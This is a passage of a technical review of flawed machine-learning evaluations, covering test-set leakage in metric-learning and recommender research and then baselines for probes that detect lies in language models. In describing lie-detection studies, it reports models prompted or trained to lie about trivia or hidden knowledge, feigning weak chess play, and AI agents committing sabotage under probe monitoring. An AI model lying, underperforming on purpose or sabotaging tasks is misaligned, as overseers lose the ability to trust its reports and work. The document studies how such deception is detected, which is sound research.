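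Most of the papers had no validation set. Their authors measured accuracy on the test classes at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. Others trained for a fixed number of steps without explaining how they chose it, and still tuned their other settings on the test classes.

A small calculation shows why this inflates a score. Suppose $k$ saved versions of a network are equally good, and their measured accuracies differ only by chance, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the $k$ measurements exceeds the true accuracy by $0.56\sigma$ on average for $k=2$, by $1.54\sigma$ for $k=10$ and by $2.51\sigma$ for $k=100$. Versions saved shortly after one another make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be this inflation for the new method and the baseline. The equation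 from the previous section then becomes

$$\text{reported gain} = (s_A - s_B) + (d_B - d_A) + (b_A - b_B) + \varepsilon .$$

The inflation cancels only if both methods had the same chance to benefit from it. If an author tries a hundred versions of a new loss on the test set but runs the baseline once, $b_A$ will be larger than $b_B$.

Papers also changed the network along with the loss. These networks have already learned to classify ordinary photos, and some start out much better than others. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on CUB200 and 43.5% on Cars196, while the older GoogLeNet scores 41.1% and 33.9%. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 but compared its method with ones that used GoogLeNet, so its method started 7.6 points ahead on CUB200 and 9.6 on Cars196. A 2019 paper doesn't mention a smaller change, which is that its code keeps certain normalisation layers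 fixed during training. According to a comment in the code, this adds two points on CUB200.

Finally, the baselines were weak. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the lowest scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only $N/2$ pairs or $N/3$ triplets from each batch of $N$ images. In a batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs, or about 10 of the 2,688 possible triplets. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, but the best value is usually around 0.1.

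The margin matters because many networks scale their vectors to length 1, so no distance can exceed 2. Take a triplet with $d_{ap}=0.6$ and $d_{an}=0.9$, which is already in the right order. With a margin of 0.1, its loss is 0, so training concentrates on triplets that are still wrong. With a margin of 1, its loss is 0.7, so training continues to adjust it. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

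### The comparison on equal terms

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 losses with the same network, image cropping and batch size. They ran one of the losses both with and without a special method for choosing pairs. For each loss, they tried 50 settings using Bayesian search, which picks new settings based on the results so far.

They judged every setting by four-fold cross-validation. They divided the training classes into four groups, trained on three and measured accuracy on the fourth, then rotated the groups. Each validation score therefore came from classes the network had not seen, just as the test score would. New photos of the training classes would have been a poor substitute, because the test asks about unfamiliar classes. The validation score also decided when to stop training and which saved version to keep. Only then did they turn to the test classes, with ten runs at the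 chosen settings. These are the average precisions at 1, in percent, for some of the losses, with the vectors of the four cross-validation networks joined together:

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network before metric learning) | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
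| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On CUB200, the contrastive loss from 2006 scored higher than every newer method. On Cars196, CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points, which is far outside the 95% confidence intervals (±0.24 for CosFace and ±0.43 for the contrastive loss) and means a fifth fewer errors. ArcFace led by 3.1 points on SOP. So some gains disappeared, and others remained but were much smaller than the papers had claimed. Musgrave and colleagues call the improvements over time "marginal at best", which fits CUB200 but understates the gains on the other two datasets.

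CosFace and ArcFace come from face recognition, but nothing in them is specific to faces. Metric-learning researchers had consistently left such losses out of their experiments, even though they were among the strongest competitors, and had compared new methods with badly run old ones.

The confidence intervals also give an idea of how much test-set feedback could matter. The contrastive loss on CUB200 has an interval of ±0.31 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points across single runs. Reporting the best of ten runs instead of the mean would add about 0.7 points, roughly the difference between the contrastive loss and ArcFace on that dataset.

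The protocol's shared batch size of 32 disadvantaged one method, FastAP, much as a shared vector length disadvantaged some recommenders. FastAP came last on CUB200 with batches of 32, but with batches of 256 it improved markedly and matched the other methods.

### A parallel study with different tuning

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison at about the same time in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They trained ResNet50 with 14 losses, averaged five runs for each, and tuned each loss's settings on small grids around the values in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues point out that this study did not address test-set feedback and that its search near published values was narrower than their own.

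Both studies nonetheless found that the methods' scores are much closer than the literature suggests. The studies also largely agree on which gains were real. The table gives ArcFace's lead over the contrastive loss in percentage points. Musgrave and colleagues scored their networks jointly and one at a time.

| Dataset | Musgrave and colleagues, joined | Musgrave and colleagues, single | Roth and colleagues |
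|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Cars196 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| SOP | +3.1 | +1.5 | +4.5 |

The agreement is stronger evidence than either study alone, because the networks, the search methods and the code were different.

The two studies disagree about other methods. The margin loss was one of the two best on average in the study by Roth and colleagues but came last on SOP in the study by Musgrave and colleagues. This is probably because Roth and colleagues combined it with a sampling rule that picks images of other classes at a wide range of distances, while Musgrave and colleagues ran it without one. On Cars196, this rule raised the triplet loss's score from 70.6% with randomly chosen triplets to 79.1%, slightly below ArcFace's 79.2%. A paper that reported a gain over "the triplet loss" could have used either version as its baseline.

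### Test data in the training of recommenders

Test-set feedback was also common in recommender research. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues read the original code for the 12 neural recommenders they replicated. In seven cases, the original researchers had chosen the number of passes through the training data by test score. Some had taken the best value of each measure from a different point in training, so no single trained model had all the scores in their tables.

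A bug in the public code for ConvNCF, a recommendation method, leaked the test answers more directly. ConvNCF learns to rank the items a user chose above a sample of items the user did not choose. The code left the test items out of that sample, so training lowered the scores of other items but never those of the items that would later count as correct. A later version of the code fixed this.

SpectralCF, a 2018 method that treats users and items as a graph, did well against the replication's baselines on only one of three datasets, the one for which its authors had published their training-test split. The SpectralCF paper describes the split as random. In a random split, an item that is popular in the training set should be about equally popular in the test set, but item popularity differed visibly between these two sets.

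Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues confirmed this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a few items attract nearly all the interactions. It was 0.78 for the full dataset and should have been close to that in both parts. In the published test set it was 0.92. They made a new random division, tuned SpectralCF again on it and measured recall among the top 20 recommendations:

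| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 0.181 |
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.189 |
| Nearest neighbours (similar users) | 0.300 |
| Linear model (EASE) | 0.309 |

SpectralCF's advantage disappeared completely. A skewed test set is a different fault from leakage, since no test labels need to enter training, but it too shows readers a gain that a correct test would not. The skew could be found only by checking the data.

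### Training on the future

Recommender tests can also leak when researchers follow standard procedure. The common leave-one-out design hides each user's last interaction and trains on everything else. The model therefore predicts a user's last choice from that user's earlier ones, but it also learns from other users, whose interactions may have happened later. If Anna's last rating is from 2012 and Ben kept rating films until 2018, the model uses Ben's later ratings to predict what Anna chose in 2012.

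Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, explain that only a split at a fixed date, with all training data before it and all test data after it, avoids leakage. They cite a survey of 85 papers from leading venues between 2017 and 2019, in which 12.3% used such a split, 53.7% used random splits and 28% used leave-one-out.

To measure the effect, they took ten years of data from each of four datasets and tested four models on the last interactions of users who stopped in year 5. They first trained the models on data up to year 5, then added one year at a time through year 10, tuning the models again each time. With the later data added, all four models began to recommend items that did not yet exist at the time of the test. With data through year 10, about 8% of NeuMF's recommendations on the Yelp dataset (5,205 of roughly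 62,000) were such items.

Compared with training only up to year 5, including later data changed accuracy by between −38.1% and +89.5%. Both extremes come from NeuMF on the two Amazon datasets, which had only 652 and 829 test cases. On MovieLens, with 3,171 test cases, the changes for all models lay between −9.3% and +17.2%. Accuracy can rise because later data can reveal what similar users went on to like, and it can fall because later data also fills the recommendations with items the user could not have chosen.

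These figures don't isolate the effect of leakage, because adding later years also adds training data. The Amazon music training set grew from about 18,000 interactions to 114,000, and a model trained on six times as much data might improve for that reason alone.

Leakage sometimes changed the order of the methods, which is what matters for a comparison. On MovieLens, LightGCN moved from fourth place to second when all later years were included, while BPR fell from second to fourth. The top model on MovieLens and Yelp did not change, but on the two Amazon datasets first place alternated between two models. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons with this kind of leakage are meaningless. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that a clear winner can stay first but the order of methods with similar scores is unreliable.

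### How common leakage is and how much it adds

Leakage is widespread outside these two fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected earlier reviews from sciences that had adopted machine learning and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. There is no matching count of papers without leakage, so this total can't be converted to a rate. It also doesn't measure how much the typical error changed a result.

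Simon Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the size of the error for different kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets. Each was a table of examples with two possible labels, and the median dataset had 1,901 rows and 18 features. He ran each analysis correctly and again with one deliberate mistake, and compared the AUROC:

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all the data | 0.000 |
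| Compressing the features (PCA) using all the data | +0.001 |
| Stopping training by the test score | +0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | +0.013 |
| Replacing categories by their average label, test labels included | +0.021 |
| Choosing the best of 10 configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 |

Apart from early stopping, the mistakes that involved selecting on held-out data raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.045, which is large compared with many reported gains. For example, the confidence probe in the first section beat the better of two text baselines by 0.035. This compares only sizes, but it shows that a gain of a few hundredths is weak evidence of improvement if the author chose the layer or the penalty on the test set.

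The individual figures are rough. With only one candidate, there is nothing to select, so the change should be zero. It was −0.021 for configurations and +0.013 for algorithms, and the algorithms figure was the same with five or 11 candidates. The correct and faulty procedures must therefore have differed in some way besides selection. The figure for seeds is also uncertain. In a second experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, whose fitting procedure has no random element.

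Part of the 0.040 increase is real improvement, because the faulty procedure found better configurations while the correct one picked a configuration at random. Roth separated this improvement from luck by assuming that differences between seeds are pure luck. On this assumption, luck accounts for about 90% of the increase at 2,000 rows but only about 10% at 10,000 rows. Truth datasets with one or two thousand statements are in the range where luck accounts for most of the increase.

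Leakage can help one method more than another, even when both train on the same faulty data. Roth copied test rows into the training set and found that flexible models, which can memorise single examples, gained more than simple ones. A decision tree's AUROC rose by 0.011 more than logistic regression's with 5% duplicates, and by 0.064 more with 30%. A complex new method can therefore appear to beat a simple baseline only because it memorises the leaked examples better.

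Ignoring time added 0.023 on average in 14 datasets with real dates, though the effect was positive in only 57% of them. It produced no increase in 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should be of little use for predicting future ones.

The mistakes that textbooks warn about most had negligible effects on these datasets. Scaling, PCA, calibration, removing outliers, encoding categories as numbers and grouping values into bins each changed AUROC by 0.001 or less when fitted on all the data. Doing scaling, encoding and PCA together this way lowered it by 0.007. However, the expected error from such steps grows with the ratio of features to rows, which was about 0.01 in the median dataset but is about 2 for a truth probe with 4,096 activation entries and 2,000 statements.

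The bias from feature selection can grow with the ratio of features to rows. Using all the labels to choose features before splitting the data raised measured performance by an average of 0.001 in 72 datasets with typical dimensions and 0.018 in 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows. In some datasets with about as many features as rows, the increase was as large as 0.10. Selecting the activation entries most correlated with truth before setting aside the test statements is the same mistake.

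## Choosing the baselines a truth probe has to beat

Even without leakage, a high score does not show that a probe found something in the activations that simpler methods would miss. If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.90, the wording of the statements may have been enough to separate true from false, or the model may have been able to judge them correctly if asked directly. Each of the following baselines tests one such explanation.

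| Baseline | What it uses | What a gain over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same procedure with the labels in random order | The score comes from chance or from choosing settings on the test data |
| Text-only classifier | Length, word counts or sentence embeddings | True and false examples simply differ in wording |
| The model's own output | Token probabilities, P(True) or a follow-up question | Asking the model would work as well |
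| A stronger model | The transcript | A capable reader would notice the falsehood |
| Tuned logistic regression | The same activations | A simple probe would work as well as the new one |
| A probe on another model | That model's activations as it reads the same text | The signal is in the text and not specific to the model that answered |

Few papers need all six baselines. A paper claiming that its new probe beats older ones mainly needs a comparison with tuned logistic regression, but one claiming to have found a model's internal beliefs needs the other five as well.

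### Shuffled labels

In this check, a researcher shuffles the labels of the whole dataset and repeats every step, including the choice of layer and penalty. The shuffled labels are unrelated to truth, so the AUROC should average 0.5 across shuffles, and a higher average reveals leakage. For example, with 50 true and 50 false statements, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.058. By the same calculation as for the metric-learning papers, someone who tried ten unrelated settings and reported the best test score would get about 0.59 on average.

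Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, used a version of this check that cannot detect leakage. They compared 22 detectors of hallucinations (statements that are false or unsupported by a given source) on six datasets. For the highest scores, they kept the trained probe, shuffled only the test labels 30 times and reported the mean AUROC. The means were between 0.495 and 0.502, but any detector would average about 0.5, even one trained on the test answers, because shuffled labels are unrelated to its scores. The spread of the shuffled scores would have been more useful, since it shows how often chance alone reaches the real score.

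### Text-only classifiers

A text-only classifier should use the same input text as the model and the same training examples as the probe. Response length is a good first feature because it is very easy to test.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has enough comparisons to show how much the choice of baseline matters. It uses RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 responses in which six language models from 2023 answered questions, summarised documents or described data. Human annotators marked every passage that the source material did not support. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of a separate model, Qwen2.5 14B, as it reads the source and the response.

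| Detector | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.664 | 0.230 |
| Which model wrote the response | 0.720 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 0.728 | 0.166 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.030 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | |

The second row is calculated from the published error rates. Unsupported material appears in 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. A detector that recognised only each model's writing style could reach 0.72 by ranking responses by their model's error rate.

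LettuceDetect-large is a text classifier that its developers fine-tuned on the same annotations. The probe's lead over this baseline shrinks to 0.030, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.045. The lead does not come from recognising authors, because it is still 0.031 when both methods rank each author's responses separately and the results are averaged. Model size might explain some of the lead, since LettuceDetect-large has 396 million parameters and Qwen2.5 14B has about 14 billion. A probe on the 3B version of Qwen2.5 leads by only 0.015.

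The probe nonetheless adds information. A weighted average of its score and LettuceDetect's reached an AUROC of 0.924, 0.060 higher than the text classifier alone. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights give almost the same result.

A text baseline can also have an unfair advantage. Hussain and Kantarcioglu wanted to know whether wording alone could explain high scores on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs right answers with wrong ones from ChatGPT. Their control represents each answer by its word counts, with less weight on common words (tf-idf), and measures the similarity of two answers:

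$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the wrong answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the correct reference answer. They reported an AUROC of 0.98 for this control on HaluEval and concluded that any detector with a similar score was only picking up differences in wording.

The formula cannot produce that number. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". The formula compares "Sydney" with "Canberra" whichever answer is being scored, so both get the same score. If every question contributes both of its answers, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

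Perhaps the code compares the answer under test with the reference. "Canberra" would then score 1 because it matches the reference, and "Sydney" would score 0. That would explain the control's 0.98 on HaluEval, but the control should then also score nearly 1 on the other datasets of paired answers, where it scored only 0.71 and 0.69. On either reading, the control uses the correct answer, so a high score doesn't show that wrong answers have a recognisable style.

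Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts that contain both answers, so the model could make the same comparison. The appropriate control would then be a classifier trained on the whole prompt.

The paper's better evidence comes from comparing supplied answers with ones the model generated. Its own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers and 0.62 with generated ones. The drop could come from differences in wording, as the paper argues, but it has another possible cause. A model may often represent its own errors as true, which should make them harder to detect than errors somebody wrote for it. A text-only classifier trained on both versions could separate the two explanations. If its score also fell from near 0.96 to near 0.62, wording would be the likely cause.

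The control's scores also undermine the claim that the other datasets are clean. A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows the control scoring about 0.50 on the two datasets with generated answers, but the results table gives 0.77 for one of them, HaluBench, and no value for the other, RAGTruth.

### The model's own output

Several baselines use only the model's outputs. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Another, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is true. A third compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?"

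These baselines differ considerably in strength. For Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported 0.51 for token probabilities, 0.68 for P(True) and 0.75 for the best probe that passed their check. The gain from reading activations is therefore 0.24 over token probabilities and 0.07 over P(True).

The wording of the question matters too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared four prompts. With Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 across prompts and kinds of lie. Asking whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?" at every model size. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about itself.

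Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, which included no examples. It scored 0.728 with Qwen2.5 14B and 0.418, worse than chance, with Llama 3.1 8B. They acknowledge that these scores are lower bounds on what prompting could achieve. The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompt used none, so the probe's lead of at least 0.166 partly reflects the value of labels.

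A fairer comparison also gives the baseline labelled examples to learn from. Cooney and colleagues did this with a 2023 detector that asks a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie. For each question, it records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a logistic regression learns from these 50 numbers. They compared it with the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and with their own follow-up probe, which reads activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?". Each of the three learned from a different set of labelled examples, which may also affect the results.

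In the test, system prompts told the models either to be honest or to lie about trivia questions that they could answer correctly. The last column shows the scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the model's written reasoning but not the system prompt. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest answers classified correctly.

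| Model | Deception probe | Follow-up probe | 50 questions | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Median of 29 models | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

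All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The probes' advantage over the 50 questions is small. The deception probe was better than the questions on 18 of the 29 models and worse on eight, while the follow-up probe was better on 13 and worse on 13. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and AUROC, which does not, can rank the detectors differently. On the two Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues used for further tests, the 50 questions had the highest AUROC, at 0.93, against 0.91 and 0.87 for the probes.

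They also tried reading the activations at the answers to the 50 questions instead of the probabilities. This lowered the median score across 20 models from 0.81 to 0.76. The activations should contain at least as much information as the probabilities, so the classifier is probably the reason for the lower score. It used one fixed layer, while a grid search had picked the layer for the main probes.

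Prompted lies may be easier to detect than lies a model has learned in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something, such as the fact that they knew the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. On these models, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for both probes and to 0.62 for the 50 questions. This is a clear advantage for the probes, but a direct question might have been a stronger baseline than the 50 questions.

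Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight such models, seven of them from the earlier study. They asked questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of replies admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for their transformer probe. The two studies selected their examples differently, so the AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.908 are only roughly comparable. Still, the new probe seems to perform much better than older probes but no better than asking the model directly.

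Another of their tests used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint that sometimes led the model to change its answer, and counted the change as a lie. The probe and the direct question both scored near the maximum on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The probe outperformed the direct question on Qwen3.5-2B and on two of the three Nemotron-3 models.

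Asking a model directly is a poor baseline when its answers about itself are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it did not have, such as inventing citations. It answered that it had them in 17.5% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Many earlier studies of lie detection used Llama 3.3 70B, so their probes may have looked good partly because this baseline was weak.

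### A stronger model reading the transcript

A prompted baseline can use a different model. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, such as pressure to contradict a known fact or to pretend to be bad at chess. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half. These detectors are fine-tuned language models rather than linear probes, but comparing them with prompting raises the same issue.

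Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model. Neither more training nor combining more kinds of lie helped. Detectors did transfer between similar tasks, for example from denying the ability to make text pictures to playing chess badly on purpose. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

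The result for Qwen3-235B probably overstates how well it recognises lies. GPT-5 assigned the final labels after reading the transcripts along with information about how the researchers had produced them, and it changed about 25% of the original labels. One of the four prompts gave the detector almost the same instructions and definitions that GPT-5 had received, so a high score with that prompt may partly reflect agreement between two similarly instructed models rather than accuracy. On samples of about ten transcripts each, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 100% of the time on flattery but only 60% on lies in games. In some settings, a detector could also read the system prompt that told the model to lie.

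These problems also affect the fine-tuned detectors, which learned from the same labels. The results still show that beating a small prompted model is not enough when a larger one is available.

Cooney and colleagues found mostly similar results. GPT-5.5 Pro beat both probes on 27 of 32 models. It lost to both on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before answering. On those four models it scored 0.52 to 0.60, while the probes scored 0.70 to 0.84. Much of its advantage therefore came from reading the reasoning, and probes may be more useful where no reasoning is visible or where it cannot be trusted.

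On the models trained to lie, GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the better probe. Cooney and colleagues point out that their selection of examples favoured the judge, because they had discarded those in which the model's reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found the opposite when they monitored AI agents for sabotage. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best of their four probes caught more sabotage than prompted readers that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. They had trained the probes on about 153,000 examples, which were far more varied than the training data in most earlier work. Negative results for probes in other studies may therefore depend on the training data as well as the choice of readers.

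A strong reader can also do well for reasons unrelated to the model's beliefs. If it knows more facts than the model, it can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. In another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, models from Chinese developers answered 90 politically sensitive questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which answers were false. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 would get a perfect score because its own judgments set the labels, but Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that no such outside reader is available.

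### Logistic regression on the same activations

The baselines so far test whether activations are useful at all. Testing whether a new way of reading them is useful requires comparing it with a tuned logistic regression on the same activations. The tuning matters because Rathmayr and colleagues raised the AUROC by about 0.1 for the full activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B just by choosing a better penalty.

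DRIFT is a good example of a method that this baseline makes unnecessary. It takes activations from four layers, calculates the differences between every pair of layers and fits a logistic regression to the result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared it with two simpler methods. One joins the activations of three layers without calculating differences. The other, which they call SAPLMA after Azaria and Mitchell's probe, is a logistic regression on one layer and one token, although the original was a small neural network. These are the average AUROCs over 12 models:

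| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Joined layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| One layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

The differences between layers add nothing on HaluBench and make the probe worse on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report this openly, which many papers that propose a new method do not. Without the two simpler probes as baselines, DRIFT would have looked like an improvement, since it scored 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama 3.3 70B and the best of the remaining older methods scored 0.87.

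*Beyond Liars' Bench* compared logistic regression with more elaborate probes, all trained on 1,000 examples from one dataset and tested on four others. On Mistral Small 3.1 24B, logistic regression averaged 0.47, a method that separates truth from negation 0.48, and a quadratic probe 0.42. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe was ahead, with 0.54 against 0.49. The paper did not test these differences for significance. None of the probes was much better than chance, so the results are weak evidence about which is best, but they do show that extra complexity did not solve the transfer problem.

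More complex probes sometimes help. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two linear probes and two that combine many tokens and layers. The more complex probes consistently beat the linear ones in the test with misleading hints, but all four did about equally well on the political questions.

### A probe on another model

Suppose one model writes a false answer and a second model, the observer, reads it. If a probe on the observer works as well as a probe on the first model, the signal is probably in the text. Any capable reader can compute such a signal, so it is not evidence of what the first model believed.

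Rathmayr and colleagues showed that a probe can work very well on an observer, meaning a model that did not write the responses being judged. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth with four different observers. To check whether the probe needed examples from every model that wrote responses, they retrained it with one of those models left out, and the AUROC changed by about 0.02 at most. Observer probes are older than their paper suggests, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite one from 2025.

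The observer-probe experiments did not include a probe trained on the generating models' own activations under the same conditions, although four of the six generating models are open. The results therefore can't show whether the generating model's activations contain anything extra. The closest comparison is with ReDeEP, which reads those activations and has a published AUROC of 0.824 on responses by Llama 2 13B, where the observer probe scored 0.916. But ReDeEP did not learn from RAGTruth's annotations in the same way, so the difference doesn't settle the question.

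An observer has to fail some tests, such as the one by Hollinsworth and colleagues in which two models give the same denial of a hidden goal and only one is lying. The observer's activations are the same in both cases, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. A probe on the two models' own activations reached 0.995, which shows that these activations differ in a way that can't be seen in the text. Tests like this support claims about a model's beliefs much better than RAGTruth can.

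### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested their detectors on RAGTruth and reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and called the dataset an unsolved benchmark.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose activations the probe reads | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B |
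| Training responses | 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | 100 | 2,700 |
| Numbers per response given to the probe | 49,164 (DRIFT) | 512 |
| AUROC | 0.47 (DRIFT) | 0.879–0.894 |

The choice of observer doesn't explain the gap. *PARALLAX* presents RAGTruth as a test on freely generated answers, but the human labels are for responses from the six 2023 models. Llama 3.3 70B was not one of them, so it was probably also an observer.

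The amount of training data explains part of the difference. DRIFT had about 120 input numbers per training response, while the probe of Rathmayr and colleagues had about 30 training responses per input number. When they cross-validated on 5,000 responses, their AUROC was 0.733 to 0.803, clearly lower than with the full training set but still far above chance. The small test set adds noise, but not enough to matter here. With 100 responses, a detector no better than chance would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases, so one with a true AUROC of 0.88 would almost never score 0.47.

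The version of SAPLMA in *PARALLAX* scored 0.46, and comparison with other results also suggests that something went wrong. Response length alone scores 0.664 on the full RAGTruth test set, and Rathmayr and colleagues cite a published score of 0.803 for SAPLMA on responses by Llama models.

The replication itself shows several signs of weak baselines. As described there, ACT fits a logistic regression to the joined activations of several layers, which is nearly the same as the joined-layer probe above. Yet on Llama 3.3 70B, ACT scored 0.49 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HaluBench, while the joined-layer probe scored 0.74 and 0.91. As with the MovieLens baselines, such large differences between near-identical methods probably come from how they were run.

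The appendix gives a temperature of 0 for all text generation, which normally makes a model produce the same response every time. If that setting applied to the methods that compare several responses to the same prompt, they had no differences to measure. Two of these methods, SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on all six datasets.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The main results table gives 0.78 on RAGTruth for a probe that measures how much activations vary between responses, but the text gives a maximum of 0.57. DRIFT's score on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The method that learns from deliberately corrupted answers scores 0.54 on HaluEval in one place and 0.97 in another.

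For these reasons, *PARALLAX* doesn't show that most published detectors fail or that RAGTruth is unsolved. Its comparison of DRIFT with the two simpler probes is more reliable because the result was similar across 12 models. A replication can avoid much of this uncertainty by first reproducing a published score for each older method. If SAPLMA scores 0.46 where earlier work reported about 0.80, the difference needs an explanation before SAPLMA can serve as a baseline.

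## A worked case: contrast-consistent search and its replications

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a useful case for trying out these baselines because several groups have re-examined it. Burns and colleagues introduced the method, which needs no truth labels, in 2022 and reported that it was four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Later researchers compared it with simpler methods and tested it on data designed to make it fail. We can use their results to estimate how much of the gain came from CCS itself.

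### How CCS works

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. Burns and colleagues expected that few features in a model other than truth would obey this rule. The method has five steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question followed by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and store the activations at the last token.
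3. Subtract the average activation of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the clearest difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns the two activation vectors into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$.
5. Repeat the fitting from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

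The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Here is the calculation for two questions, with made-up probabilities:

| Question | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
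|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The average loss is 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives 0.85 for the first question and 0.45 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the answers are "yes" and "no". These answers are correct, even though the probe assigned both "yes" and "no" a probability above 0.5 on the second question.

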